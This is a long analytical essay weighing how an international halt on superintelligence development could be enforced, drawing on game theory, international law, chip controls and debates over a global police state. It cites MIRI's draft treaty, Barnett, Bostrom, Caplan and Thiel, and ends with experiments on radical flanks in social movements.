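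Many treaties leave such threats unsaid, but Scher and colleagues wrote theirs down because they think the threat is essential to the agreement and works better if everyone understands it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, take the same view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest an even lower limit, making it illegal to keep more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 outside international monitoring. If a country outside the treaty insisted on building a large data centre, they say the treaty's members should explain how frightened they are and ask it to stop. If it refused, they say the members should destroy the data centre by sabotage or conventional attack, even if the country threatened to answer with nuclear weapons.

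### Why a halt might need a penalty

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to halt or race. The table gives A's payoff and then B's, in invented units.

| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B halts, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by halting. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by halting. A does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 1, though each would get 3 if both halted.

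Now suppose a state that breaks the halt pays a penalty *F* if the others detect the breach, which happens with probability *d*. Racing alone is then worth 4 − *dF*, so a mutual halt is stable if

*d* × *F* > 1

If other countries detect half of all breaches, the penalty must be more than twice what a country gains from a breach, and if they detect only one in ten, it must be more than ten times the gain. Sanctions might therefore be enough to enforce a halt with good inspections, but a halt with poor inspections would require a much harsher penalty.

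The formula assumes that punishment always follows detection, but punishing a violator can also hurt the punisher. Suppose B discovers that A is racing. B can race too, which is worth 1, or attack A's project and lose *K* by doing so. If the attack restores the halt, it is worth 3 − *K*, so B should attack only if *K* is less than 2. Against a small country without powerful allies, *K* might be 0.5. Against a nuclear power, a one-in-five chance of a war that B counts as a loss of 20 makes *K* equal to 4. B would then do better to race, and A can work this out in advance. Even if B attacked half the times it caught A racing, the penalty would have to exceed 4 to deter A when *d* is 0.5.

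The analysis so far assumes that racing alone is a state's best outcome. A government that thinks its own superintelligence might destroy it will disagree. If it scores such a catastrophe at −10, it prefers a mutual halt to racing alone once it puts the chance of catastrophe above about 7%, a figure between the medians in the two surveys of AI researchers.

If fear of catastrophe reduces the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, the payoffs become those of the Stag Hunt in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on cooperation between AI systems. In that game, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. If both states halt, neither has a reason to cheat, so they need no penalty. But a state that halts while the other races still gets 0, so it halts only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.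 Inspections that provide this assurance are therefore more useful to it than the threat of bombing. A government certain that superintelligence will kill everyone, whoever builds it, would halt even without that assurance, because it gains nothing by racing.

Fear also makes a government more willing to punish others. If B thinks a race is worth −10 to it, rather than 1, it would accept a loss of up to 13 to restore the halt. A frightened coalition can therefore make believable threats, but it mainly needs to threaten governments that don't share its fear. Those governments are the most likely to think that the coalition is bluffing, or that its talk of extinction is an excuse to hold them back.

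### RAND's models and the trust dilemma

RAND researchers have built more careful versions of this game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. The country that gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If one hurries and the other doesn't, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either hurries, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

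(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains by hurrying while its rival doesn't. If we invent values of 10 for *A*, 2 for *B* and 0.25 for *x*, that gain is 2. Each country then hurries whatever the other does if *c* is 1, but both can safely stay at the baseline pace if *c* is 3.

But even when *c* is 3, a country that expects its rival to hurry should hurry too, because it will face the added danger anyway and hurrying improves its chance of coming first. The model is therefore less reassuring than the Stag Hunt alone might suggest, since two governments that both understand the danger can still race out of distrust.

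The model has no penalties, but adding one is easy. With *c* at 1, an expected penalty of more than 1 keeps both countries at the baseline pace once they are there. If both are already hurrying, neither will slow down alone unless the expected penalty exceeds 2. On these numbers, ending a race takes twice the penalty needed to prevent one, and a coalition of countries that were racing would have trouble justifying the larger penalty. Agreeing early would be much easier, though governments would then have less evidence that they need to agree.

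Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Countries can then punish a cheat without military force by speeding up permanently. This works if they value the years before AGI enough and can see who is cheating. It may fail when AGI is close, because the cheat might get AGI before the punishment hurts. In the version where each country chooses one pace for good, suppose *c* is 1 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round. Staying at the baseline pace then has to bring at least 0.11 more per round than hurrying. If the chance is 50%, it has to bring at least 1 more. The case for military force is therefore strongest when AGI is close, because the threat to resume the race may no longer deter cheating.

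In the model, though, one of the two countries is certain to build AGI, and the careful choice only makes that AGI safer, so the model does not quite describe a halt. It also assumes that both governments agree about the danger, whereas the dispute over enforcement is largely about governments that don't.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic. In his basic model of the United States and China, both would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does best by sabotaging the other. New weapons, repeated play and the possibility of striking first all make the problem worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse or loss of control. In his model, a country uses sabotage to betray its rival, whereas the MIRI draft would use it to enforce an agreement. A government whose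 training run had just been sabotaged might be unable to tell which of these its rival intended.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the beliefs that make people want to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival, then racing risks a great-power war and loss of control of the AI, and could also undermine liberal democracy. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called a Stag Hunt, and should prefer to cooperate. This argument works well against someone who holds both beliefs, but not against a leader who cares more about winning than about survival, or who thinks his own engineers can control anything they build. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, likewise find conditions in which a moratorium serves a state's own interest. *The Selfish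 Moratorium*, their summary for general readers from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, leaves open whether those conditions hold today.

The online summary of *The Manhattan Trap* adds that states could check compliance because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the economy. That seems too hopeful, because the companies closest to building such a system also sell AI to the public and use the same kinds of chips for both. The MIRI draft needs inspectors inside data centres largely for this reason.

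### Whether threats would help or spoil an agreement

Fear of attack could push governments to negotiate, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope. The draft also offers a reward for joining, since only members could buy AI chips or own large clusters. In another MIRI report, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) suggest that a standoff like MAIM might turn into a verified agreement, and ask what would make this possible. They rate the risk of war as high in the standoff and low under an agreed halt. The low rating seems to assume that governments join willingly and the halt holds. If it takes bombing to make them join or stay, the route to the halt carries the same risk of war as the standoff.

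Threats could do the most damage to inspections. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures a rival can also show it where to attack. The MIRI draft makes this problem severe because a government would give its rivals an up-to-date list of its AI clusters and gather the chips into fewer sites, which Scher and colleagues note would be easier to disable. A government that didn't expect its rivals to keep their word would see this as handing them a list of targets.

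The treaty game shows how a harsher penalty could weaken a halt. Suppose the penalty is 3 and inspectors detect half of all breaches. The expected penalty is 1.5, enough to keep the halt stable. The coalition then threatens heavier strikes, which raises the penalty to 4, but frightened governments hide their chips and turn inspectors away, so detection falls to one in five. The expected penalty is now 0.8, and the halt fails. These numbers are invented, but inspectors have lost access after real attacks. Iran shut inspectors out of most of its nuclear sites after the attacks of 2025 and 2026. Scher and colleagues cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 as a precedent for enforcing inspections. The inspectors left just before the bombing, and no UN weapons inspectors returned for almost four years.

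Governments may also settle for a weaker agreement than they need. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but Daley points out that neither number came from them. Each government chose its number according to how much doubt it would tolerate. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that required inspectors. An AI treaty might similarly limit giant data centres, which satellites can see, but not research into better methods. If Scher and colleagues are right about how fast methods improve, such a treaty would help for a few years at most.

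Chips that produce cryptographic proof of how they have been used, without revealing the details, could make inspections less intrusive. Daley thinks they would help but not end the problem, because better AI also lets inspectors infer more secrets from whatever they collect. He also thinks a country confident of a lasting lead might refuse even an agreement to warn its rival of large training runs. "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists," he writes. A threat could give the leading country a reason to accept, but only if admitting inspectors made it safer than refusing them. A coalition might therefore promise not to attack any declared site while inspectors still had access, and reserve its threats for countries that hid clusters or expelled inspectors. The draft contains no such promise, although its requirement of credible evidence would give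 some protection to a member that kept to the limits.

### What international law allows

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. A magazine writer who calls for airstrikes does not break this rule, but a government that announced it would bomb foreign data centres might, since the International Court of Justice has held that threatening unlawful force is unlawful. The two main exceptions to the ban are self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" and force that the Security Council authorises to deal with a threat to peace.

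Scher and colleagues base their military measures on the right of self-defence, and argue that the speed and scale of the danger may require pre-emptive action. Many governments accept that a state may use force just before it is attacked. The usual standard comes from a dispute between the United States and Britain over an incident in 1837, and requires a need so urgent that it leaves no time to deliberate. Bombing an AI project years before its model could be dangerous would fail that test. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The raid, which Yudkowsky cites as a precedent, is therefore poor legal support for striking AI projects, although Israel suffered few consequences.

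The strongest legal argument for striking a data centre is that nobody wrote the UN Charter with extinction in mind. If a project were about to kill everyone, most people would think it absurd to wait for an armed attack. But any government that wanted to stop a rival could claim such a danger, and courts have no test for whether a superintelligence project poses one. China could also invoke a wider right of self-defence to strike American data centres.

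A treaty can solve part of this if members agree in advance to let others destroy illegal clusters on their territory, much as African Union members accept that the Union may intervene to stop genocide. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent still holds if the government withdraws it just before a strike. A treaty also can't take away the rights of countries that never signed it, and the UN Charter prevails wherever the two conflict.

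The UN Security Council could impose a halt on those countries, because its binding resolutions apply to every UN member. In 2004, for example, it ordered all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. It could declare unmonitored superintelligence projects a threat to peace, set up inspections and authorise force. But any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) could veto such a resolution. This lawful route would therefore work best against weak states with no protector on the Council, and would not work against the United States and China, the two countries most likely to build a superintelligence.

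Even in a lawful war, attackers may hit only military objectives, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction brings a definite military advantage. A data centre that helps an army choose targets could qualify, but one that serves only banks and hospitals would not. If a data centre does both, attackers may be able to strike it unless the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. The same test applies to power stations, which homes and hospitals also rely on.

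A company training a dangerous model for commercial use fits these rules badly. The model might be more dangerous than any weapon, yet the data centre contributes nothing to anyone's military action. A strike would be easier to defend if the armed forces planned to use the finished model, because the law also considers an object's intended use. The MIRI draft would help a little by keeping AI chips apart from other computers, though Scher and colleagues want this mainly to simplify inspections. They chose not to require data centres to be far from cities, partly because they expect members could shut the data centres down without much harm to people nearby.

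The table summarises how the law would probably treat each kind of action against a country at peace with the attacker.

| Action | Lawful without the Security Council? |
|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips, or barring one's own banks and insurers from a project | Generally yes |
| Switching off chips through a device the owner's government agreed to | Yes, while its consent lasts |
| Secretly corrupting a training run | Disputed |
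| A cyberattack that physically wrecks chips | Probably not |
| Seizing chips from a foreign ship on the high seas | Usually not, without consent from the country where the ship is registered |
| Bombing a data centre because of what its AI may later do | No, on the usual reading |

The Council could authorise anything in the table, although a strike would still have to obey the rules on targets.

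Normally, no neutral judge would decide before an attack that a site was in breach. A state that claims self-defence makes the first judgement itself and then reports to the Security Council. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its authority. Nuclear inspectors report to the IAEA's board, which can refer a country to the Security Council. The technical body in the draft could do the same for AI, and a finding of breach from it could become a condition for any attack. Scher and colleagues fear there might not be time for this.

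Leaders who expected everyone to die would probably not let the law stop them, but the legality of a strike could still affect the risk of war. If the Council approved a strike, the attackers would have more allies and the target would have less support for retaliation, which would reduce *K*. An unlawful strike would raise *K* and set a precedent that other governments might use to justify strikes on weaker evidence.

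### Enforcement without bombing

A smaller penalty can deter better than a larger one if governments are more willing to impose it. Suppose again that half of violations are detected. If the coalition responds to every detected violation with sanctions that impose a loss of 3, a violator's expected loss is 1.5, which is enough to keep a halt stable. An airstrike would impose a loss of 10, but if the coalition carried one out after only one in ten detected violations, the expected loss would be 0.5, which is too small to keep the halt stable.

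The simplest penalty is to refuse to supply chips. Under the draft, members would normally deny AI chips and chipmaking machines to any country outside the agreement. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips over the internet, but members could also cut off this access and access to existing AI models. The Executive Council could also cap the number of chips made each year, so that no member could stockpile enough to leave the agreement and finish a superintelligence before anyone reacted. Chip denial would work least well against China, which is building its own supply chain.

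Broader sanctions can hurt a country that already has its chips, but they may not stop it. Scher and colleagues concede that the penalties North Korea suffered weren't enough to stop it from leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and building a bomb. A country that depends on trade would have more to lose than North Korea did. If that country were China, though, the coalition would also lose a good deal, since many economies depend on Chinese goods.

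Governments could also put pressure on companies through finance and insurance. A large AI data centre can cost tens of billions of dollars, so its owners usually need lenders and insurers. Governments could forbid their own banks and insurers to deal with any cluster that the inspectors had not registered. The G7 countries tried something similar in 2022, when they let their companies insure and ship Russian oil only if the buyer paid no more than a set price. Russia moved much of its oil trade to old tankers insured elsewhere. A government that thought AI would decide its future could also pay for a data centre itself, so these controls would stop a private company more easily than a state.

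Shared off-switches would let the coalition enforce a halt more directly. Barnett and Scher use "Off Switch" broadly, for all the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop AI development on demand. They argue that even people who don't want a halt now should want the ability to have one. The MIRI draft mentions literal switches, which the United States and China could install in each other's clusters so that either could permanently shut down the other's. Alternatively, new chips could need regular permission from several countries to keep working, so if a country left the agreement, its chips would stop working once the others stopped approving them. Countries could also put important clusters in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew.

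Such a switch could stop a forbidden training run without killing anyone or sending aircraft into foreign territory. Its users could also be far more confident of success than if they launched a cyberattack, because the other side would have agreed to install it. In the treaty game, *K* would be small even against a nuclear power. The switch would be most useful against the United States and China, which neither the Security Council nor an air force could easily restrain.

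Governments would have good reasons to hesitate. A rival that could shut down a country's AI could do so in a trade dispute or at the start of a war, and a hacker might learn to do it too. By the time a switch existed, banks and hospitals might depend on the same clusters. Requiring several countries to agree before a shutdown would reduce the risk of misuse, but it would also let a violator's ally block the shutdown. The technology isn't ready either. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chip controls able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since.

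Off-switches also work only on chips that contain them. A country could hide older chips or make its own without off-switches. If a coalition found a cluster of such chips and sanctions failed, it would still have to choose between attacking the cluster and letting the project continue.

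## Whether a lasting halt would need a worldwide police state

Hidden clusters would get harder to find the longer a halt lasted, because better algorithms let people train an equally capable system on fewer chips. A coalition could begin by monitoring only the giant data centres that satellites can photograph. Over the years it would have to extend monitoring to equipment small enough to fit in an office, and eventually perhaps in a bedroom. It would then need to watch far more people much more closely, and be able to punish any of them in any country. Critics fear that this would end in a police state that nobody could overthrow. Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* counts permanent global tyranny as an existential risk in its own right.

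### How fast the limit would have to fall

Suppose that training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today, and that the number needed falls by a factor *f* each year. After *t* years it takes

100,000 ÷ *f*ᵗ

The MIRI researchers who drafted the treaty estimate that *f* is about three. At that rate, the number of chips needed would fall by a factor of 243 in five years, to about 410. These would fit in one large room and use roughly as much electricity as 400 or 500 American homes. After ten years, two chips would be enough.

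If the original 100,000 chips were H100s, a cluster of 16, small enough to escape registration under the draft, could train the dangerous system after about eight years. A group willing to train for 1,000 days instead of 100 could do it in under six.

Nobody knows *f* precisely. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues, working with the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months, but their 95% interval ran from 5 to 14 months. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tested the main improvements on small models and reviewed others. Together, these improvements explained less than a hundredfold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year at most. Much of the remaining gain came from methods that help more as compute grows.

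| Assumption | *f* | Chips after 5 years | Chips after 10 years | Years until 16 chips suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, upper limit for small models | 1.5 | 12,300 | 1,500 | 21 |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 | 5,100 | 260 | 15 |
| Draft treaty | 3 | 410 | 2 | 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 | 24 | Fewer than 1 | 5 |

The top row may be the most relevant to a halt, because a halt forbids the large training runs on which some improvements depend. But people could keep using existing AI models, which might help them find better algorithms. All these estimates come from years when companies were free to train whatever they could afford, so the rate under a halt could fall outside the table's range.

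Better chips would shorten these times. Matthew Barnett noted in 2023 that the price of computing had halved every two to three years since 1945. If that continued for five years, a buyer would get about four times as much compute for the same money, and about 100 chips could do the work of the 410. A treaty could freeze chip design, but then everyone who uses computers for other purposes would also go without better chips.

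Once a single room of chips was enough to build a dangerous AI, airstrikes would be of little use. Police with the power to search buildings would have to enforce the halt, and if a country refused to search, foreign police or soldiers would have to do it.

### Barnett's argument for a world government

In a 2023 essay, Barnett put the chance at 10–50% that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten extra years with no fixed end date. His political argument starts from an estimate of the human brain's computing power. He inferred from it that people should eventually be able to train human-level AI with only about 10²⁴ operations, which cost about $1 million at the time. The draft treaty would allow training runs up to that same limit. The brain shows that some very efficient method exists, but not that researchers will find it soon.

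He then compared AI with tax havens. Governments broadly agree that tax havens harm them, but they have failed to close the havens because each one profits from staying open. A country that broke an AI halt could profit much more, and Barnett thought it might become richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. Only a world government could make every country comply despite that temptation, and creating one might mean war with the countries that refused. He concluded that a halt of more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, though he called this uncertain. He also agreed that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state if the catastrophe were clearly imminent.

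The comparison with tax havens works best for governments that don't believe in the danger, since governments that do have much less reason to cheat, as in the treaty game. Unlike a tax haven, a country that hosted AI development during a halt would also need equipment that only a few companies can make.

Another reply is that governments and voters would abandon the halt before they accepted a police state. Barnett allowed that his argument could show a long halt to be impossible rather than terrible, and he thought either counted against asking for one. But the two have very different effects on catastrophic risk. A police state might never end, whereas a halt that collapsed after fifteen years would still have gained some time, though any overhang that had built up would reduce that gain.

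### Bostrom on when extreme policing might be justified

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) asks what would happen if some invention made mass destruction easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In one example, anybody could build a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to use such a weapon whatever the punishment, so states would have to stop every attack in advance.

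In the system he describes, everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send video and sound to computers for analysis. If the software noticed something suspicious, an officer would look at the recording and could send a drone or a police unit. He calculates that watching the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's income. He doesn't present this as a recommendation, but he expects that most people would support it after a few great cities had been ruined.

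Other black balls threaten civilisation through governments, for example by making it safe to strike a rival first. Bostrom thinks watching citizens would help much less against these dangers and might even make wars worse. Preventing them requires a body that can make states cooperate. He gives a race to build superintelligence as a real example. Few organisations can now train the most capable systems, so AI belongs mainly in this group. If training becomes as cheap as Barnett expects, AI will resemble the home-made bomb, and a halt would then also need closer policing of citizens. The table gives a rough idea of when this would happen.

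Bostrom acknowledges that close surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let a majority suppress unpopular ways of life. He also warns that if a bad ideology captured a world government, no rival state would be left to show that people could live better. He calls a surveillance system built in advance and kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism", since anyone who seized it could switch it on. But such a system would take years to build, and there might be only days of warning. He suggests that a system built carefully in calm times, with several independent bodies sharing control, might be less dangerous than one that a frightened government rushed into use.

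Bostrom reaches no overall verdict. His argument supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everybody condemns, and people don't yet see training an AI model that way. A coalition that closely policed AI training today would be enforcing a rule that many of the people it watched thought pointless, and it would probably need harsher methods than he has in mind.

### Technologies that stopped without a police state

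Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied technologies that people gave up or held back, thinks Barnett and Belrose overlook the possibility that ordinary regulation could stall AI, as it did nuclear power. In 1973 the American government projected that nuclear power would supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but it has supplied about a fifth since the late 1980s. Regulators kept tightening the rules until new plants were no longer profitable, while the rest of society carried on. Most innovation in an industry comes from a few places, and when regulation breaks up one of these centres, the innovation usually doesn't just move abroad. Heninger also expects algorithms to improve much more slowly once money and talented people have left for other fields.

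His examples faced very different pressures, which the table sets out.

| Technology | Commercial pressure | Military pressure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Moderate, since coal and gas did the same job | Strong for submarines | The United States started almost no new power stations for decades, but its navy kept building reactors |
| Cooling the planet by geoengineering | Weak | Weak | Opposition from scientists and activists blocked most field research |
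| Genetic modification of babies | Weak so far | Weak | A Chinese researcher did it, and China jailed him |
| Biological weapons | Almost none | Strong at times | The Soviet Union signed the ban and secretly kept a large programme |
| Nuclear weapons | Almost none | Very strong | About ten countries have them, far fewer than could |

Societies quietly held back from technologies that few people stood to gain from. Parents who edit an embryo, for example, wait decades to learn whether it worked, and embryo editing gives armies no advantage in war. Where armed forces wanted a technology, several got it, and one great power cheated on a treaty for years. AI is under both commercial and military pressure, since companies are investing enormous sums in it and many officials believe it will decide which country is strongest.

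But none of these restrictions, including those on weapons, produced a worldwide police state. The record therefore gives more reason to fear that people would evade a halt on AI than that it would lead to tyranny. Most of Heninger's cases cover about fifty years, and he admits that we can learn little from history about a halt lasting a thousand years. He also doubts that a police state would last that long, unless each new generation of its leaders came to believe in it.

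*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* takes a position between these two. It supports a good deal of restraint as AI approaches transformative power, but presents international restraint as the hard part and regulation within one country as more promising.

### How likely a lasting tyranny is

Writing for Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. One path he feared was that exaggerated fears of doomsday would become the excuse for a world government. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, based on a calculation the charity calls highly simplified. The two estimates may be closer than they look, since Caplan's 5% works out at about half a percentage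 point per century.

In an earlier post for Econlib (2005), Caplan explained why such regimes have usually ended. He argued that a totalitarian state lasts only if each leader's successors still believe in its ideology. While freer countries exist, the state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they see abroad weakens their belief. Under a world government, there would be no freer countries to have this effect. By this reasoning, a halt that leaves many separate countries competing in everything except AI is much less dangerous than one that merges them.

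The earlier test can include this danger. Let *t* be the chance of lasting worldwide tyranny that a policy adds, and *u* the badness of that tyranny relative to an AI catastrophe. The policy passes only if

*q* × *r* > *w* × *s* + *t* × *u*

In the first row of the worked example, the policy gained 5 points and the risk of war subtracted 3 for someone who counts deaths, leaving 2. If that person thinks tyranny is half as bad as an AI catastrophe (*u* = 0.5), the policy still passes as long as it adds less than 4 percentage points to the chance of tyranny. For someone who cares mainly about future generations, the risk of war subtracted only 0.25 points, but that person should probably set *u* near 1, because a tyranny without end would spoil the whole future. The police state is therefore a much greater objection for them than the war, and the policy would narrowly fail if it doubled Caplan's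 5% chance of tyranny.

The investor Peter Thiel thinks that fear could bring about a worldwide police state. In the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, an interview recorded in October 2024, he discussed two old novels that don't explain why people submit when the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy, takes over the world. Thiel suggested that since the atomic bomb, the Antichrist could win people over by constantly talking about Armageddon. To stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI, Thiel said, a world state would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere", and life under it would be like East Germany with no escape. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* also argues that people harmed by a world government could not move elsewhere.

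In *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, D'Ancona quotes Thiel's view that world governance is "the default political solution people have" for existential risks. Thiel suggested at Oxford in 2023 that people should perhaps fear a one-world totalitarian state more than Armageddon, according to The New Republic's *What’s Up With Peter Thiel’s Obsession With the Antichrist?*.

In July 2026 Thiel and Sam Wolfe published an essay that applies this to people who campaign for AI safety. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, writes that the essay casts Yudkowsky as an unwitting helper of the Antichrist, because moratoriums and worldwide treaties would build the institutions that a tyrant needs. Lichtenberg objects that the theory condemns everyone who might regulate Thiel's investments and leaves no way to discuss any regulation in good faith. Thiel also co-founded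 Palantir, a surveillance and data-analysis company, which seems inconsistent with his fear of a state that watches everyone.

Thiel's interests don't make him wrong, and history is a better test of his claim. People have feared nuclear war since 1945, and some, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted a world government to prevent it. Bostrom points out that after decades of this fear, governments had agreed only on limited disarmament, and no body could force them to do more. He takes this as a warning that the world may fail to cooperate in time. It is also evidence against Thiel, since the most widely shared fear of catastrophe so far came nowhere near producing a world state. Fear of AI might be stronger, but it would have to overcome the same rivalries between governments.

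### Controlling chips instead of people

Supporters of a halt reply to Thiel's point about keystrokes that enforcers would need to monitor chips, not people. So few factories make advanced chips that the coalition could count their output and send every powerful chip to a registered site. Most citizens would notice this no more than they notice inspections of nuclear power stations.

This answer holds for as long as a dangerous system needs more chips than a person can gather unseen. That is about eight years using the draft treaty's figure for algorithms, and from 5 to 21 years across the table. The answer also depends on collecting chips early. If a tenth of all hidden chips broke down each year, about a third would still work after ten years, and with *f* at three, each could by then do what had once taken 59,000. Eventually the coalition would have to control even single chips, and then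 perhaps gaming computers. That would be very intrusive, but less so than making everyone wear a camera around their neck.

The alternative is to slow progress in algorithms. If limits on research cut *f* from 3 to 1.2, the time until 16 chips sufficed would grow from eight years to about 48. The draft treaty would ban some research for this reason. The mildest way to enforce such a ban is to stop companies and universities from paying for the work, which would remove most of the people and nearly all of the large experiments. Governments might also have to stop publication if the remaining enthusiasts made steady progress, because anyone with a few chips could use what they posted online.

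Barnett thought that stopping them would require using police against what is ordinarily free speech. Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap at best, because others can rediscover what a government suppresses. In 1979 the American government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but gave up after a newspaper published similar material. Readers still couldn't build the bomb, because they had no way to get the nuclear material. With AI, a group that already has the chips might need little more than a published algorithm, so a leak would do more harm. A halt of about a decade could therefore probably work without censorship, but one of several decades would probably need either censorship or control of nearly every powerful chip.

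Leaving AI alone also risks tyranny. A dictator depends on soldiers, police and officials who may refuse an order, and AI could replace many of them. Bostrom's tags also rely on AI to interpret what they record. In his 2005 post, Caplan warned about world government and about any technology that helps a totalitarian state solve the problem of succession. An AI that enforced its founder's wishes after his death would be such a technology. So *t* has to measure the difference between a world with the halt and one without it. If a few governments or companies would otherwise gain sole control of superintelligence, a halt might lower the chance of lasting tyranny, making *t* negative. That is more plausible for a halt that several rival powers run together than for one imposed by a single power that keeps its own AI.

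### What a halt that never ended would cost

A halt can also do lasting harm by outliving its purpose. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power stations for three months, and the suspension became a complete phase-out. Scientists did lift their 1974 moratorium on some genetic engineering fairly quickly, but they were able to agree on what would make the work safe. Barnett doubts that anyone could prove an AI system safe within decades, because the main fear is that it would hide its intentions even under close examination. Companies that wanted to end the halt would also face people who wanted to keep it for other reasons, such as saving their jobs.

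Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe superintelligence would prevent half of the roughly 60 million annual deaths, and that without a halt it would arrive immediately, with an 80% chance of being safe. Each year of delay would then lead to 24 million more deaths in expectation. A halt that removed a quarter of a 20% risk of extinction would save an expected 400 million of the 8 billion people alive, so after about 17 years it would have lost more lives than it saved. A halt that removed the whole risk would reach that point after about 67 years. Barnett cites work by the economist Chad Jones suggesting that people might reasonably accept a surprisingly high risk of extinction to get AI sooner. Jones's results depend heavily on how quickly extra wealth stops making people better off.

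Someone who cares mainly about future generations will hardly mind a delay of 67 years. By Barnett's account, Bostrom calculated that a delay of more than ten million years could be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by one percentage point. But this holds only if the delay ends. If people came to see a world without advanced AI as natural and never lifted the ban, they might lose most of the future that the halt was supposed to protect. Heninger is less worried, because other industries would keep improving, and he expects the typical person to be much richer in a century even without AGI. A fixed end date would make a permanent halt less likely, but anyone with hidden chips would then know how long they had to wait.

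## What the calls themselves do to politics, races and private violence

No government has yet agreed to a worldwide halt or bombed a data centre to enforce one, but the call for such measures has been in print since March 2023. That call could change what voters accept, what leaders fear and what a few desperate people do, even if no government ever acts on it.

### Whether an extreme demand helps milder ones

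Sociologists call the more extreme groups in a movement its radical flank. A radical flank that calls for airstrikes might help the moderates by making a six-month pause sound mild, or hurt them by convincing the public that everyone who worries about AI is a fanatic.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants first read about one campaign group. The experiments varied the group's aims and tactics separately, so some people read about a group pursuing an extreme aim peacefully, and others about a group pursuing a modest aim violently. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated it.

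The first experiment was about animal rights. The modest aim was to improve conditions on factory farms, and the extreme aim was to end all human use of animals. The peaceful group held marches and teach-ins, while the radical group blocked traffic, poured animals' blood over meat lorries and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. The table gives average support on a seven-point scale.

| What people read about the first group | Support for the first group | Support for the moderate group |
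|---|---|---|
| Modest aims | 4.46 | About 5.1 |
| Extreme aims | 2.53 | About 5.1 |
| Peaceful tactics | 3.94 | 5.01 |
| Radical tactics | 2.99 | 5.25 |

Radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by one point but raised support for the moderates by about a quarter of a point. Extreme aims lowered support for the radical group by almost two points and had no measurable effect on support for the moderates, although people identified with the moderates slightly more.

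In the second experiment, on climate change, some participants read about a group that wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and others about a group that damaged oil companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars. The violent tactics raised support for the moderate group from 69 to 73 on a 100-point scale. The extreme aim had no significant effect on any rating of the moderates. In both experiments the gain from radical tactics was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers differ), and did not depend on which party people supported. Simpson and colleagues think a radical group's violence makes the moderate group's methods look milder, so people identify with the moderates more. They suspect stated aims matter less because outsiders trust actions more than words.

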